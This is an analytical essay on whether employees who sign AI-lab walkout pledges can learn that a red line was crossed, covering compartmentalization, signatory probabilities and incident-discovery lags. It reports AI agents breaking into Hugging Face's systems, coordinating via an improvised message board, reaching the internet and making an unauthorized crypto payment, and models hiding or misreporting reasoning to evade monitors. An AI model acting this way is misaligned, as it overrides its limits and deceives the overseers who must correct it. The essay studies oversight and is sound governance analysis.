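# Whether AI lab employees can observe that a pledge's red line was crossed

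## What a red-line pledge asks its signatories to know

A red-line pledge is a promise among employees of an AI lab that they will all respond in a certain way, such as by resigning or stopping work for some months, if the lab does a certain thing. "Lab" here means a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable AI models. The pledge relies on the bargaining power of researchers whom these companies would struggle to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that researchers at OpenAI say they helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. A single resignation makes the news for a day or two, but several hundred in the same week could stall a lab's research, so a lab that expects them has a reason not to cross the line.

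Employees have to find out that the red line was crossed, because a threat to walk out is weak if nobody will hear about the crossing.

The employees who have made the pledge are its *signatories*. The *red line* is the conduct or state of affairs they object to, and a *crossing* is an instance of it, whether or not anybody knows. The *trigger* is the event that obliges them to act under the pledge's wording. The red line and the trigger can be the same or different. If employees who object to secret weapons work pledge to act when a newspaper reports such work, the work is their red line and the report is their trigger. The report is a *public trigger* because anyone can check it from public information, while an *internal trigger* is one that people can check only with information from inside the lab.

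A hypothetical pledge with an internal trigger might read, "We stop work if the lab trains a model past capability level X without safeguard Y." Level X could be a score on a test of whether a model can carry out AI research on its own. Safeguard Y could be a system that monitors the model's actions and can shut it off. This wording is about as plain as such a pledge gets, but a signatory may still not know whether the condition has been met.

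### From the crossing to a walkout

Five stages of knowledge lie between the forbidden training run and a joint response that the rest of the world believes:

1. The crossing happens.
2. Someone in the lab knows that it happened.
3. A signatory knows.
4. All the signatories know, and know that the others know.
5. Outsiders can check.

The pledge can fail at any of them, including the crossing itself if the wording does not settle what counts as one. Suppose the engineers switch monitoring on for most of the training run but exempt one cluster of machines because the software keeps crashing there. Signatories who agreed on the wording may disagree about whether safeguard Y is in place, and management has a strong incentive to choose the reading that lets work continue. A lab can also train a model that does everything level X was meant to represent but scores a point below it.

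Next, somebody has to notice that the model has passed level X. People find out what a model can do by testing it, so if nobody tests it before training is finished, it can pass that level without anyone knowing.

A signatory then has to find out, which depends partly on who signed. Suppose the lab has 3,000 employees, 300 have signed, and twelve people see the test score. If signing had nothing to do with who works on what, the chance that none of the twelve is a signatory would be 0.9^12, or about 28%. But labs do not distribute knowledge at random. They can keep a sensitive project inside a *compartment*, the group of people cleared to know about it, and managers choose who is in that group.

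A signatory who knows that the red line was crossed risks walking out alone unless she also knows that the others know, that they know she knows, and so on. The full version of this condition is called *common knowledge*.

The last group is outsiders, and the pledge can take effect without their knowing that the red line was crossed. But if reporters and regulators cannot check what happened, the lab can deny it or call it a misunderstanding, and 300 signatories will have given up their pay over a disputed claim.

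The losses at each stage multiply, so few crossings may make it through all of them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after a crossing each later stage has a four in five chance of following from the one before it. The signatories then reach shared knowledge in about 51% of crossings (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and outsiders can check in about 41%. The stages don't have to happen in order, since a leak to a newspaper can carry a fact from one insider to everybody in a morning.

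### The kinds of fact a red line can rest on

How hard those stages are depends on which of roughly five kinds of fact is involved. A training decision is the lab's choice to start, continue or enlarge a model's training run. A safeguard's status is whether the protection exists, is running and works. An evaluation result is what a test of a model's abilities or behaviour showed. A customer's use is what a buyer does with the model. A change of published policy is the lab's decision to rewrite or drop a rule it had made public.

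The invented pledge's red line is crossed only if three things are true: the lab continued training, the model had passed level X (an evaluation result), and safeguard Y was missing. A different team may hold each fact, and quite possibly nobody below the top of the company knows all three.

A change to published policy is the easiest of these to see. Google's staff didn't need a leak to know that the company had reversed its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025 (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

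A customer's use of a model is near the other end of the range. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. The Decoder reported 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Some of a lab's managers and lawyers will know whether its contract grants that permission, but they may not know whether an army then used the model to pick targets, because that happens within the army.

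Even the contract can be hard for employees to see. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that when he fought Google's Pentagon deal as an employee, senior management insisted that the company would not give in, and the company then quietly signed.

### Observable and verifiable

Economists who study contracts call a fact *observable* if the parties to an agreement can see it, and *verifiable* if a third party, typically a court, can establish it well enough to rule on it. Many facts about everyday work are observable but not verifiable. A restaurant owner and her chef may both know that the cooking has got lazy, though neither could prove it to a judge. A contract that docked the chef's pay for lazy cooking would be close to useless in court, and much of the theory of incomplete contracts, which Oliver Hart and others developed from the 1980s on, deals with what people do instead.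 Sometimes they rely on agreements they enforce themselves, as when the owner withholds a bonus or the chef leaves. Such agreements can work without verifiable facts, but the facts must still be observable, because each person's response depends on what he or she has seen.

A pledge among employees is self-enforced, since it is hard to imagine a judge ordering a signatory to quit. Her conscience and her colleagues' opinion of her hold her to her word, and both depend on knowing whether the red line was crossed. She has to believe it was crossed before she gives up a salary and perhaps a great deal of unvested stock. Her colleagues can blame her for staying only if they know that it was crossed and that she knew. If nobody can observe the crossing, nobody can tell whether a signatory who stays is breaking the pledge.

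The pledge is also odder than the chef's contract because the lab, unlike the chef, is not a party to it. The owner can walk into the kitchen and taste the soup, but the lab controls who can see the training run and has not promised its employees that they can.

Verifiability matters again once the signatories want someone else to decide whether the line was crossed. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong has suggested that a third party could keep the signatures confidential and make that decision, but conceded that this might only move the problem to someone else. That worry seems right, because the third party would need the same evidence as the employees and would start with less access to it.

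### A trigger that contains no fact about the lab

The most developed public plan for a joint walkout avoids all of these problems because the trigger is the number of signatures. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, proposes that if at least N employees at each of the frontier labs sign, each signatory will stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months. The values of N and K are left open. The provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could take a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety work.

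The plan is to first survey employees to find out whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if so, to collect signatures on a secure website. Signatories would give their real names and prove where they work, but the site would keep the names confidential unless the condition came true. Meanwhile, it would show a running tally for each lab under a code name, such as 27 for one lab, 98 for another and 125 for a third.

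The condition is that the smallest tally must be at least N. If those three labs were the whole list and N were 100, there would be no walkout, because two of the tallies fall short. Another thousand signatures at the biggest lab would not change that. If N were 25, the walkout would go ahead.

With this trigger, the five stages from a hidden training run to shared knowledge are reduced to reading a number on a public web page. Anyone can see the number, every signatory knows that the others can see it, and no one has to break a confidence to the lab to report it. Signatories still can't see whether the tallies are honest. A signatory who reads "98" has to trust that the site's operator checked 98 real employees, and according to the post, there is probably no way to authenticate a work email address without some risk of exposing its owner. That is still a much smaller problem than finding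 out what happened in somebody else's training run.

The drawback is that the trigger measures only how many people are willing to sign. It could fire in a month when the labs are behaving well, or fail to fire when a lab crosses the line the signatories feared most. The count might reflect some information about the labs, since an employee who sees something alarming may sign that evening, but her colleagues would see only that the count had gone up by one.

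The author treats the design as provisional, asking readers whether the condition should take a different form and what future evidence would make them much more likely to sign. The author also says they cannot lead the project for now and offers it to anyone who wants to take it on.

### Personal red lines, and the complaint that they are empty

In August 2026, a blogger called for individual statements from frontier lab employees that contain facts about their lab. The blogger argued that these employees are obliged to say publicly and regularly what their red lines are and whether they would leave, and that they should ideally follow through. This applied especially to employees who think the risks are catastrophic and to those who had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a staff letter from July 2026.

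The same post reports an objection. At a house party the blogger had put an earlier form of the idea to a researcher at Anthropic who works on making models more capable. The researcher expected a checkbox exercise, in which people would copy and paste a standard statement with no teeth and no consequences. (The blogger warns that the memory of the conversation is shaky.)

The complaint is one person's remark at a party, but it has some merit, largely because of observability. Someone can post "I will leave if the lab behaves recklessly" without risk, because no reader could ever catch them breaking it. Posting "I will leave if the lab drops its published rule on weapons" is riskier, because everyone will know when that happens and can check who is still there. So the complaint applies most to red lines that are vague or that only insiders can check. Unfortunately, the invented pledge about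 level X and safeguard Y has a red line that only insiders can check.

The blogger replied to the researcher by suggesting that the pledge drop the red lines. Employees could instead post every six months that they had reflected on the risks and benefits of their job and had decided to stay or leave. Like the walkout proposal, this pledge would have a trigger everyone can observe, because it depends on a date rather than on what the lab has done.

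### Whether any such pledge is in force

As of early December 2026, no collective pledge with an internal trigger appears to be in force at any lab. A pledge known only to its signatories could exist, but the secrecy would remove most of its power to deter.

Employees have acted together in other ways. In the February letter, they made a request of company leaders. In "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports 1,224 signers and endorsements of the text by both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed it, which would be unexpected if it were a threat against the company. That October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further and urged employees who put safety first to leave, in *If you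 prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). His appeal doesn't depend on a trigger, so employees don't have to find anything out before acting on it.

Some individuals' commitments do have internal triggers. One Anthropic employee has posted a sample of the things that would make him quit, including a severe or wilful violation of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. This is its *safety framework*, a published policy on which dangers the lab tests for and what it will do about them. He separates "hard" lines, which depend on an event, from "soft" ones, which depend on his best judgement. When Anthropic later rewrote the policy, a critic asked how that was not a violation in spirit, and what would count as one if that didn't. The employee answered that updating a policy and violating it are completely different actions. His examples of real violations included redacting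 too much of a risk report before external reviewers see it and retaliating against someone who reports non-compliance. Both men could read the new policy, and they still disagreed about whether the company had changed a line or crossed it. The employee's own examples would be even harder for most colleagues to judge, because someone who sees only the redacted report cannot tell what was removed.

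The closest example of a collective case is at Google DeepMind in London, where a union election covering 1,200 employees had yet to take place at the start of December. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the organisers want a contract that lets staff refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, especially technology for automated killing or for surveillance. An employee needs to know less to use a right to refuse than to act on a pledge, since she normally knows what her manager has asked her to build, though not always who will use it. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's legal position is that staff may bargain over holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies they work on.

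## Which people in a lab know the facts

An employee of an AI lab usually knows what her own team is doing but may know very little about other teams' work, often by design. Labs have trade secrets that rivals and foreign governments would like to steal, and the standard defence is to tell each secret to as few people as possible. A lab clears people for particular projects, closes the code repositories and chat channels to everyone else, and restricts what staff may discuss and where.

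Rules that limit access to information inside a lab are meant to stop spies, but they also limit what the pledge's signatories can see. An engineer who would have noticed a crossed red line if the company shared information freely among its staff may have no way of noticing it under these rules.

### Clearance by project

The best-documented early case is OpenAI's work on o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", which limits employees to projects they have clearance for. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*, colleagues needed that clearance even to discuss o1, codenamed "Strawberry", with the people building it. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that the rule covered conversations in shared office space, and that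 some staff found it almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," a person familiar with the policies told the Financial Times. OpenAI has since refined the system but kept the principle of limiting access by project.

An "everything or nothing" arrangement makes a pledge depend heavily on whether anyone in the tent has signed it. A signatory outside the tent would have heard nothing, not even a passing remark at lunch that might have led her to ask questions. A signatory inside might have known about both the training run and the test scores.

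OpenAI still restricts access in 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that only authorised staff can use the parameters of unreleased models, and that the company monitors for unusual activity by insiders. But OpenAI also shares some sensitive information with its whole staff. In June 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, sent employees a memo about plans to limit the release of the next model, and the press soon quoted from it (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

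The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' dangers, the safeguards in place and the reasons for continuing. At least 200 employees get the full text, and all staff with "regular" clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Some of these readers would probably be signatories. But the company writes the report itself, so the report will leave out any crossing that its drafters don't know about or don't consider a crossing.

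Little is public about how Google DeepMind divides information among its own staff, but more is known about how it restricts publication. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, cites a Financial Times report that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required authors to convince several colleagues before publishing. Such an embargo removes one way for an employee in a distant team to find out what her company has discovered, though colleagues can still talk to each other.

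### RAND's case for compartments

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, gives the fullest account of where this could lead. It covers how a lab could protect the techniques and know-how that make its models better or cheaper to train. A lab can lock a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on a few guarded servers. It can't do that with an idea, which exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and which an employee can give away in one conversation. The security experts RAND consulted consistently ranked human spying as the top threat.

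That is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization their central principle. If a lab can't keep a secret in one place, it can at least reduce the number of people who know all of it, so that a spy who recruits one employee gets only one piece.

They define five security levels and illustrate them with an invented employee, Dr Chen, who works on training data. Another team has found a method for training models with much less computing power, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data.

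| Level | Attacker it should stop | How Dr Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | She opens the other team's repository and reads the whole recipe. |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Her manager asks the other team's lead, who shares a summary. |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal insiders | A cleared researcher writes a sanitised summary. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between those two compartments. |
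| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Two cleared people must approve. Her copy carries a hidden marker, and software tracks anything she writes from it. |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | She doesn't know who works on the recipe. A security officer reviews the summary, which then reaches her on a physical drive. |

The RAND team leaves each lab to decide which level it needs. They label the first level "current best practice" and think many leading developers may already meet the first two. OpenAI's secrecy rules for o1, which included a codename and a list of cleared people, look closer to the third. The blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading labs at about level 3, though on RAND's general security scale.

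Suppose Dr Chen has signed the pledge and wants to know whether the lab trained a model past level X without safeguard Y. At level 1 she can look it up. At level 2 her access depends on what a manager thinks she needs for her job, and she doesn't need this. At level 3 her question may leave a record, and if she puts similar questions to several teams she will look like a thief, because the monitoring is designed to flag people who request material from many compartments. She would have to do roughly that to check all three parts of the invented red line. At level 4 the lab also monitors the building entries, travel and communications of staff who handle critical secrets, and plants false details to identify anyone who leaks them. At level 5 she wouldn't know whom to ask.

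The better a lab guards its secrets, the fewer signatories can tell when a red line has been crossed. This is uncomfortable because many potential signatories presumably also want dangerous models to be hard to steal.

The conflict is only partial, because a lab could give signatories on its staff a yes or no about a safeguard without revealing the recipe that a thief would want. The RAND measures leave some room for this. They include protection for whistleblowers from level 2 upwards, and the sanitised summaries that Dr Chen receives could also describe a safeguard. Level 4 calls for people in sensitive roles to rotate, so more employees see inside a compartment over the years. But unless the lab chooses to separate safety facts from trade secrets, the test score will probably sit in the same closed repository as the training recipe.

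### Who holds each fact, and what record it leaves

The three facts behind the invented red line start out with different people.

A company's leaders decide whether to train a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety framework, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development plans that depend on it. They must then inform the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company. At OpenAI, the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* gives the decision to the chief executive or a delegate. They take advice from the Safety Advisory Group, a panel appointed by the leadership, but can also decide without it, in which case the panel's files might contain nothing about the decision.

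A training run is harder to hide than the reasons for it. Engineers have to start it and fix it when it breaks, and someone has to secure the chips. It leaves job logs, saved copies of the half-trained model and a large block of booked computing time. An engineer who schedules the machines could know that a very big run was under way without knowing what the model could do or what leadership had been told. Stopping a run also leaves traces, although a company may announce the stop itself. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards.

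The people who built a safeguard and those on call when it fails know its status best. For models that reach a danger threshold, OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report on the planned protections, how well they work and how much risk remains. The software's settings and logs show whether the protections were running at a given time, which can differ from what the report describes. If engineers exempted a crashing cluster from monitoring, for example, the logs would show it, but a report written beforehand would not.

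Most signatories would at best see the report. Anthropic promises to track noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described and generally to disclose them in the next Risk Report, which could be months away. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026). Anyone can read that announcement, but only people with access to the monitoring system can check it.

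The team that runs an evaluation sees the result first. At OpenAI, the results then go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, any employee can also ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, which is about the most useful right a signatory could have. But the right is limited for "highly sensitive information", which could easily include a test result showing that a model had become dangerous. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August, so the right may be changed or removed.

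Labs sometimes choose to publish an evaluation result quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. A pledge that depended on this result would not have needed a signatory on the evaluation team, because everyone could read the conclusion the next day. But a lab that promptly publishes an alarming result can still withhold later ones.

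### The chance that a compartment contains a signatory

The earlier sum for the twelve people who see a test score works for a compartment of any size. If it contains k people, and a share p of the lab's employees have signed, the chance that at least one of the k is a signatory is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 10% of staff have signed the pledge, the chance that a compartment of 20 people includes at least one signer is 88%. If only 2% have signed, it is 33%. For a compartment of five, the chances fall to 41% and 10%.

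The formula also gives the size at which a compartment probably contains a signatory. For a 90% chance, a compartment needs 22 people if a tenth of the staff have signed, and 114 if only 2% have. Anthropic's promise to show full Risk Reports to 200 people therefore looks valuable, because even if only 2% of staff had signed, the chance of at least one signatory among those readers would be about 98%.

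The invented red line depends on three facts, though. If each is known only within a separate compartment of 20 people, the chance that all three compartments contain a signatory is 68% when 10% of staff have signed and about 4% when 2% have. Even then, each signatory would know only one of the facts, so they would still have to find each other and combine what they know.

All these figures assume that people in the compartment are as likely to sign as anyone else, which is doubtful for the most sensitive teams. Someone who worries a lot about a project may turn down a job on it or leave early. Managers choose whom to clear, and they may avoid people who have publicly threatened to walk out, which is a good argument for keeping the names confidential. Working on the lab's most exciting model may also make people less willing to promise to stop. If 10% of the whole staff have signed but only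 2% of those in the compartment, the chance that a team of 20 includes at least one signatory is 33%, whereas the company-wide rate would give 88%.

The teams that test for dangerous abilities and build safeguards probably attract people who worry about those dangers, so they might be more likely than other staff to sign a pledge. If so, the signers could be fairly well placed to learn of a bad test result, but not of a secret decision to train.

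The assumption of independence can also fail because people sign in groups. One respected engineer might bring her whole team along while the team next door stays out. Suppose 20% of people have signed in half the teams and nobody has in the other half. The company-wide share is still 10%, but the chance that a random team of 20 includes a signatory is now only 49%. In the extreme case, where each team signs all together or not at all, it is 10%. In general, spreading the same number of signatures unevenly across teams of the same size lowers the average chance that a team includes a signatory. An organiser who already had 300 signatures might therefore do better to look for one person in each team without a signatory than to collect another 50 from teams that already have one.

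"At least one signatory" is a weak condition, because that one person might be on holiday, or might see the test score without realising that it matters. She may also have signed a confidentiality agreement that makes her afraid to tell anyone.

### What employees find out anyway

These calculations assume that no information leaves a compartment, but in real companies some does. Some evidence suggests that people who work at AI labs know a great deal about them. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders compare what a well-connected outside researcher, a technical employee and the chief executive know about a lab. They acknowledge that labs compartmentalise information, but guess that the employee still has more than half of the information that the chief executive has and the outsider lacks.

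Buck, who wrote the first draft, says he would be indifferent between a job at a leading lab, with its private information, and a crystal ball showing what he would know as an outsider about 2.5 months later. Lab employees he asked gave similar answers, though he did not do a proper survey. He thinks the most important things insiders know are how the lab trains its models to behave and how it deals with problems that come up. Insiders have less of an advantage in knowing what new models can do, because companies usually release models soon after testing them, with some well-known exceptions.

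This is somewhat encouraging for pledges, because if the typical employee knows that much, some signatories will hear about a crossing even if none of them is in the compartment. But the estimate measures how useful inside information is overall to someone working on AI safety. A signatory needs one particular fact, such as that somebody switched off safeguard Y, and the lab may have tried especially hard to hide it. She could know nine tenths of what the chief executive knows and still lack this fact.

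Buck and Anders also expect information to spread less in the future. Competition now pushes labs to release their models quickly. A lab that got well ahead by using AI to speed up its own research would face less of that pressure. It could then keep its best models to itself, and people could gossip less.

A commenter on a forum copy of *How useful is the information you get from working inside* writes that far more trade secrets pass between labs than reach the developers of openly available models. If that is right, a pledge that covers several labs has an advantage, because a signatory at one lab might hear something that signatories at another have missed. But she would hear it as a rumour, and stopping work over a rumour about a competitor would take a good deal of courage.

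The strongest recent evidence that inside knowledge spreads is the report *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 24 November 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones.

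Evidently many people knew about these models and were willing to talk. The sources described the kind of behavior an evaluation finds, such as models hiding their reasoning or misreporting it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Conversations like these might have been enough to check a red line like "the lab has a model it cannot control". The article would not settle whether a lab had crossed the invented red line, because it doesn't identify a training run that went past a stated level without a stated safeguard. Most of the sources are also anonymous, so a signatory who read the article couldn't ask them what they had seen.

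### One physicist at Los Alamos

An employee's decision can also depend on a fact from outside her lab. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British team to work on the atomic bomb. He thought the work was justified only because Germany might get a bomb first. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled a dinner that March at the home of James Chadwick, who led the British team. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, said there that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

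Towards the end of 1944 Rotblat learned, apparently through Chadwick, that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. That removed his reason for being at Los Alamos, and he asked to leave. Scientists there could discuss physics quite freely across the laboratory, but the news about the German project came from military intelligence, and Rotblat heard it because he was close to someone senior enough to know.

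Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos on Christmas Eve 1944. Security officials had asked him not to discuss his reasons with anybody, so his colleagues were told that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience before the bomb was used. Secrecy alone can't explain why the others stayed, because Germany's surrender in May 1945 was public news and the laboratory still went on to test the bomb in July.

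## Facts the lab itself learns late or never

Rotblat could hear that the Germans had given up because someone close to him already knew, but sometimes nobody in the lab knows. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to work through tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents were responsible. Until then, a rule requiring OpenAI to tell its staff about every such attack wouldn't have helped.

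### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in, and when

According to the technical report OpenAI later published, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to agents taking a test of hacking ability. These agents were also using a message board. The staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

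On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The leaders handling it did not know about the message board or what it meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The tests resumed on 7 July.

The break-in peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face detected it within days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI agent running on an unknown model. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert went off at OpenAI, and a day later its investigators found evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July and published its technical report on 26 August.

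The *lag* is the time between a crossing and the moment a given group learns of it. If the crossing is the break-in, and it happened on 11 July, the lags were:

| Who | What they learned | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's security team | Someone had broken in | 13–15 July | 2–4 days |
| The public | An AI agent had done it, but nobody knew whose | 16 July | 5 days |
| OpenAI's investigators | The agent was probably OpenAI's | 20 July | 9 days |
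| The public | OpenAI's agents were responsible | 21 July | 10 days |
| The public | OpenAI staff had seen early signs in May and June | 26 August | 46 days |

If OpenAI had been required to tell every employee about the break-in as soon as its investigators made the connection, signatories would have heard at most a day before everyone else.

For four days, it was public knowledge that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not know that the agent was its own. A signatory at OpenAI could have read the disclosure and had no reason to connect it to her pledge. Even with a trigger as public as "a lab's agent attacks another company", signatories may have to wait to learn whether it has been met, because the attack may become public before anyone knows which lab's agent was responsible.

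OpenAI also needed some luck to find out. The alert of 19 July concerned agents' actions on OpenAI's own systems, which the company says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had investigated the attack thoroughly, whereas a victim with a weaker security team might have noticed nothing. When the safety filters of commercial AI models blocked its analysis of the attack records, it switched to an openly available model. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without that analysis.

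People at OpenAI did see the early signs. The team in May and the on-call staff in June knew roughly what the agents were doing, but they didn't see where it could lead. A signatory on either team would quite possibly have agreed with her colleagues and gone back to work. If the red line had been "an agent reaches the internet without permission", somebody at OpenAI would have known almost at once that it was crossed. Yet the leaders handling the July incident still didn't understand its importance about six weeks later, and the public got the full account after three months.

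A pledge deters a lab by giving it a reason to choose differently, but nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face. The threat of a walkout might make a lab more careful in general, but it might also make the lab less keen to investigate, since staff won't leave over an incident the lab never finds.

A red line about a decision would avoid part of this problem. An example is "the lab restarts a test before it understands what its agents did in the last one." The people at OpenAI who decided to restart its tests on 7 July knew they had made that decision, though they may have believed they understood the earlier tests well enough.

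### Incidents that took months to find

Nine days was fairly quick. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI's public list of incidents had 19 entries by mid-October. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. It had just added four from June, and it hadn't known about three of those until August or September. In one of the three, on 26 June, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September, at least 67 days later.

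The problem is probably larger than these lags show, because they cover only incidents that OpenAI eventually found. An incident from June that is still undiscovered has a longer lag than most of those listed, but nobody can include it in an average.

Labs can learn of problems faster. After the break-in, OpenAI said that it would alert staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring detects a problem, and automatically pause the work if the problem was not resolved (CyberScoop, *OpenAI*). In September it also began to introduce a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These changes should help most when monitoring already recognises the behaviour as a problem. They would help less in a case like the one on 27 June, when the alert reached people and they let the test continue, although an automatic pause would at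 least force someone to decide to restart it.

### When incidents number in the tens of thousands

Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents had happened in recent months, some in internal tests and some in the real world, and the sources thought the total could grow much larger.

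The count includes very different incidents, in which models escaped test environments, hijacked websites or tried to avoid monitoring. Some attempts failed, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the lab. Some came from tests similar to "red-teaming", in which the company tries to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

If a pledge's red line were "any incident of this kind", 30,000 incidents over 100 days would mean that the lab crossed it 300 times a day. Signatories would have to walk out as soon as they signed, or they would learn to ignore the crossings. In either case, the pledge would give the lab no reason to behave better, because the lab would expect the same response whatever it did.

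A fixed limit on the number of incidents doesn't work well either, because the number depends on how much the lab tests. Suppose one lab runs a million tests and its models misbehave in 2% of them, while another runs 10,000 and its models misbehave in 10%. The first lab would be more likely to exceed the limit, with 20,000 incidents to the second lab's 1,000, even though the second lab's models misbehave five times as often.

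The signatories could instead specify how serious an incident must be. Someone would then have to sort the incidents by severity, and at 20 minutes each, 30,000 would take one person about five years. In practice the lab would do the sorting, probably with a lot of help from AI models. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI's review had been slower than the company would have liked.

A red line like "an agent gets into another organisation's systems without permission" is easier to apply, and it would cover the Hugging Face break-in, which Altman called the most severe incident OpenAI had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing. Signatories at three companies might therefore have had to stop work in the same summer. Some would think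 that was right and others would say they had meant something worse, so it would be better for them to find out which before they sign.

### Uses that only the customer can see

OpenAI could at least search its own records to find out what its agents had done, but when an army uses a lab's model on a classified network, the relevant records may belong to the army.

In April 2026, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and no way to shut them down (Axios' *Anthropic* (2026)). The company had a reason to stress this, since the Pentagon was accusing it of interfering in military operations. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said much the same in June, when Bloomberg asked him about a missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February.

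In that campaign, the US military was using a targeting system that relies partly on Anthropic's model, Claude, to generate and rank targets. Amodei said that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models, but that he thought the company's principle that a human makes the final decision "was obeyed here". The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that it is hard to see how he could know the principle was obeyed without knowing how the models were used.

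More than three months after the strike, Anthropic's chief executive could not have told an employee whose red line was "Claude selects a target without meaningful human review" whether the strike had crossed that line. The targeting system belongs to another company, Palantir, so Anthropic is two steps away from the officer who approves a target. Someone in the military may know what Claude contributed, but classification can prevent that person from telling Anthropic. Even if a few employees with security clearance found out, they could not freely tell the other signatories.

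Turner, who left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon deal, argues that contracts for "all lawful use" make this worse. The customer doesn't have to name a use before it goes ahead, so no one at the lab gets a warning that might make them object. Google's leaders say they check that a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner asks how they can do so without knowing what the project is, and he doesn't expect the government to tell Google that it has used Gemini, Google's model, in a bombing.

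He contrasts this with a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, which Google left in February 2026 after an internal ethics review. The reviewers could assess that project because they knew what the technology was for. I think this is the strongest part of his case, because it separates a company's willingness to object from its chance to do so.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment with safety software that OpenAI operates itself. The company says this will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly with classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests.

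A classifier gives OpenAI a chance to notice a forbidden request, which it wouldn't have with no access at all. But the classifier checks only the model's inputs and outputs. If an analyst asks the model to rank a list of buildings by importance, the request could look the same whether an officer will study the answer for a week or approve a strike in ten seconds. The people who handle flagged requests would presumably also need clearance, so most signatories would still have to rely on what the company tells them.

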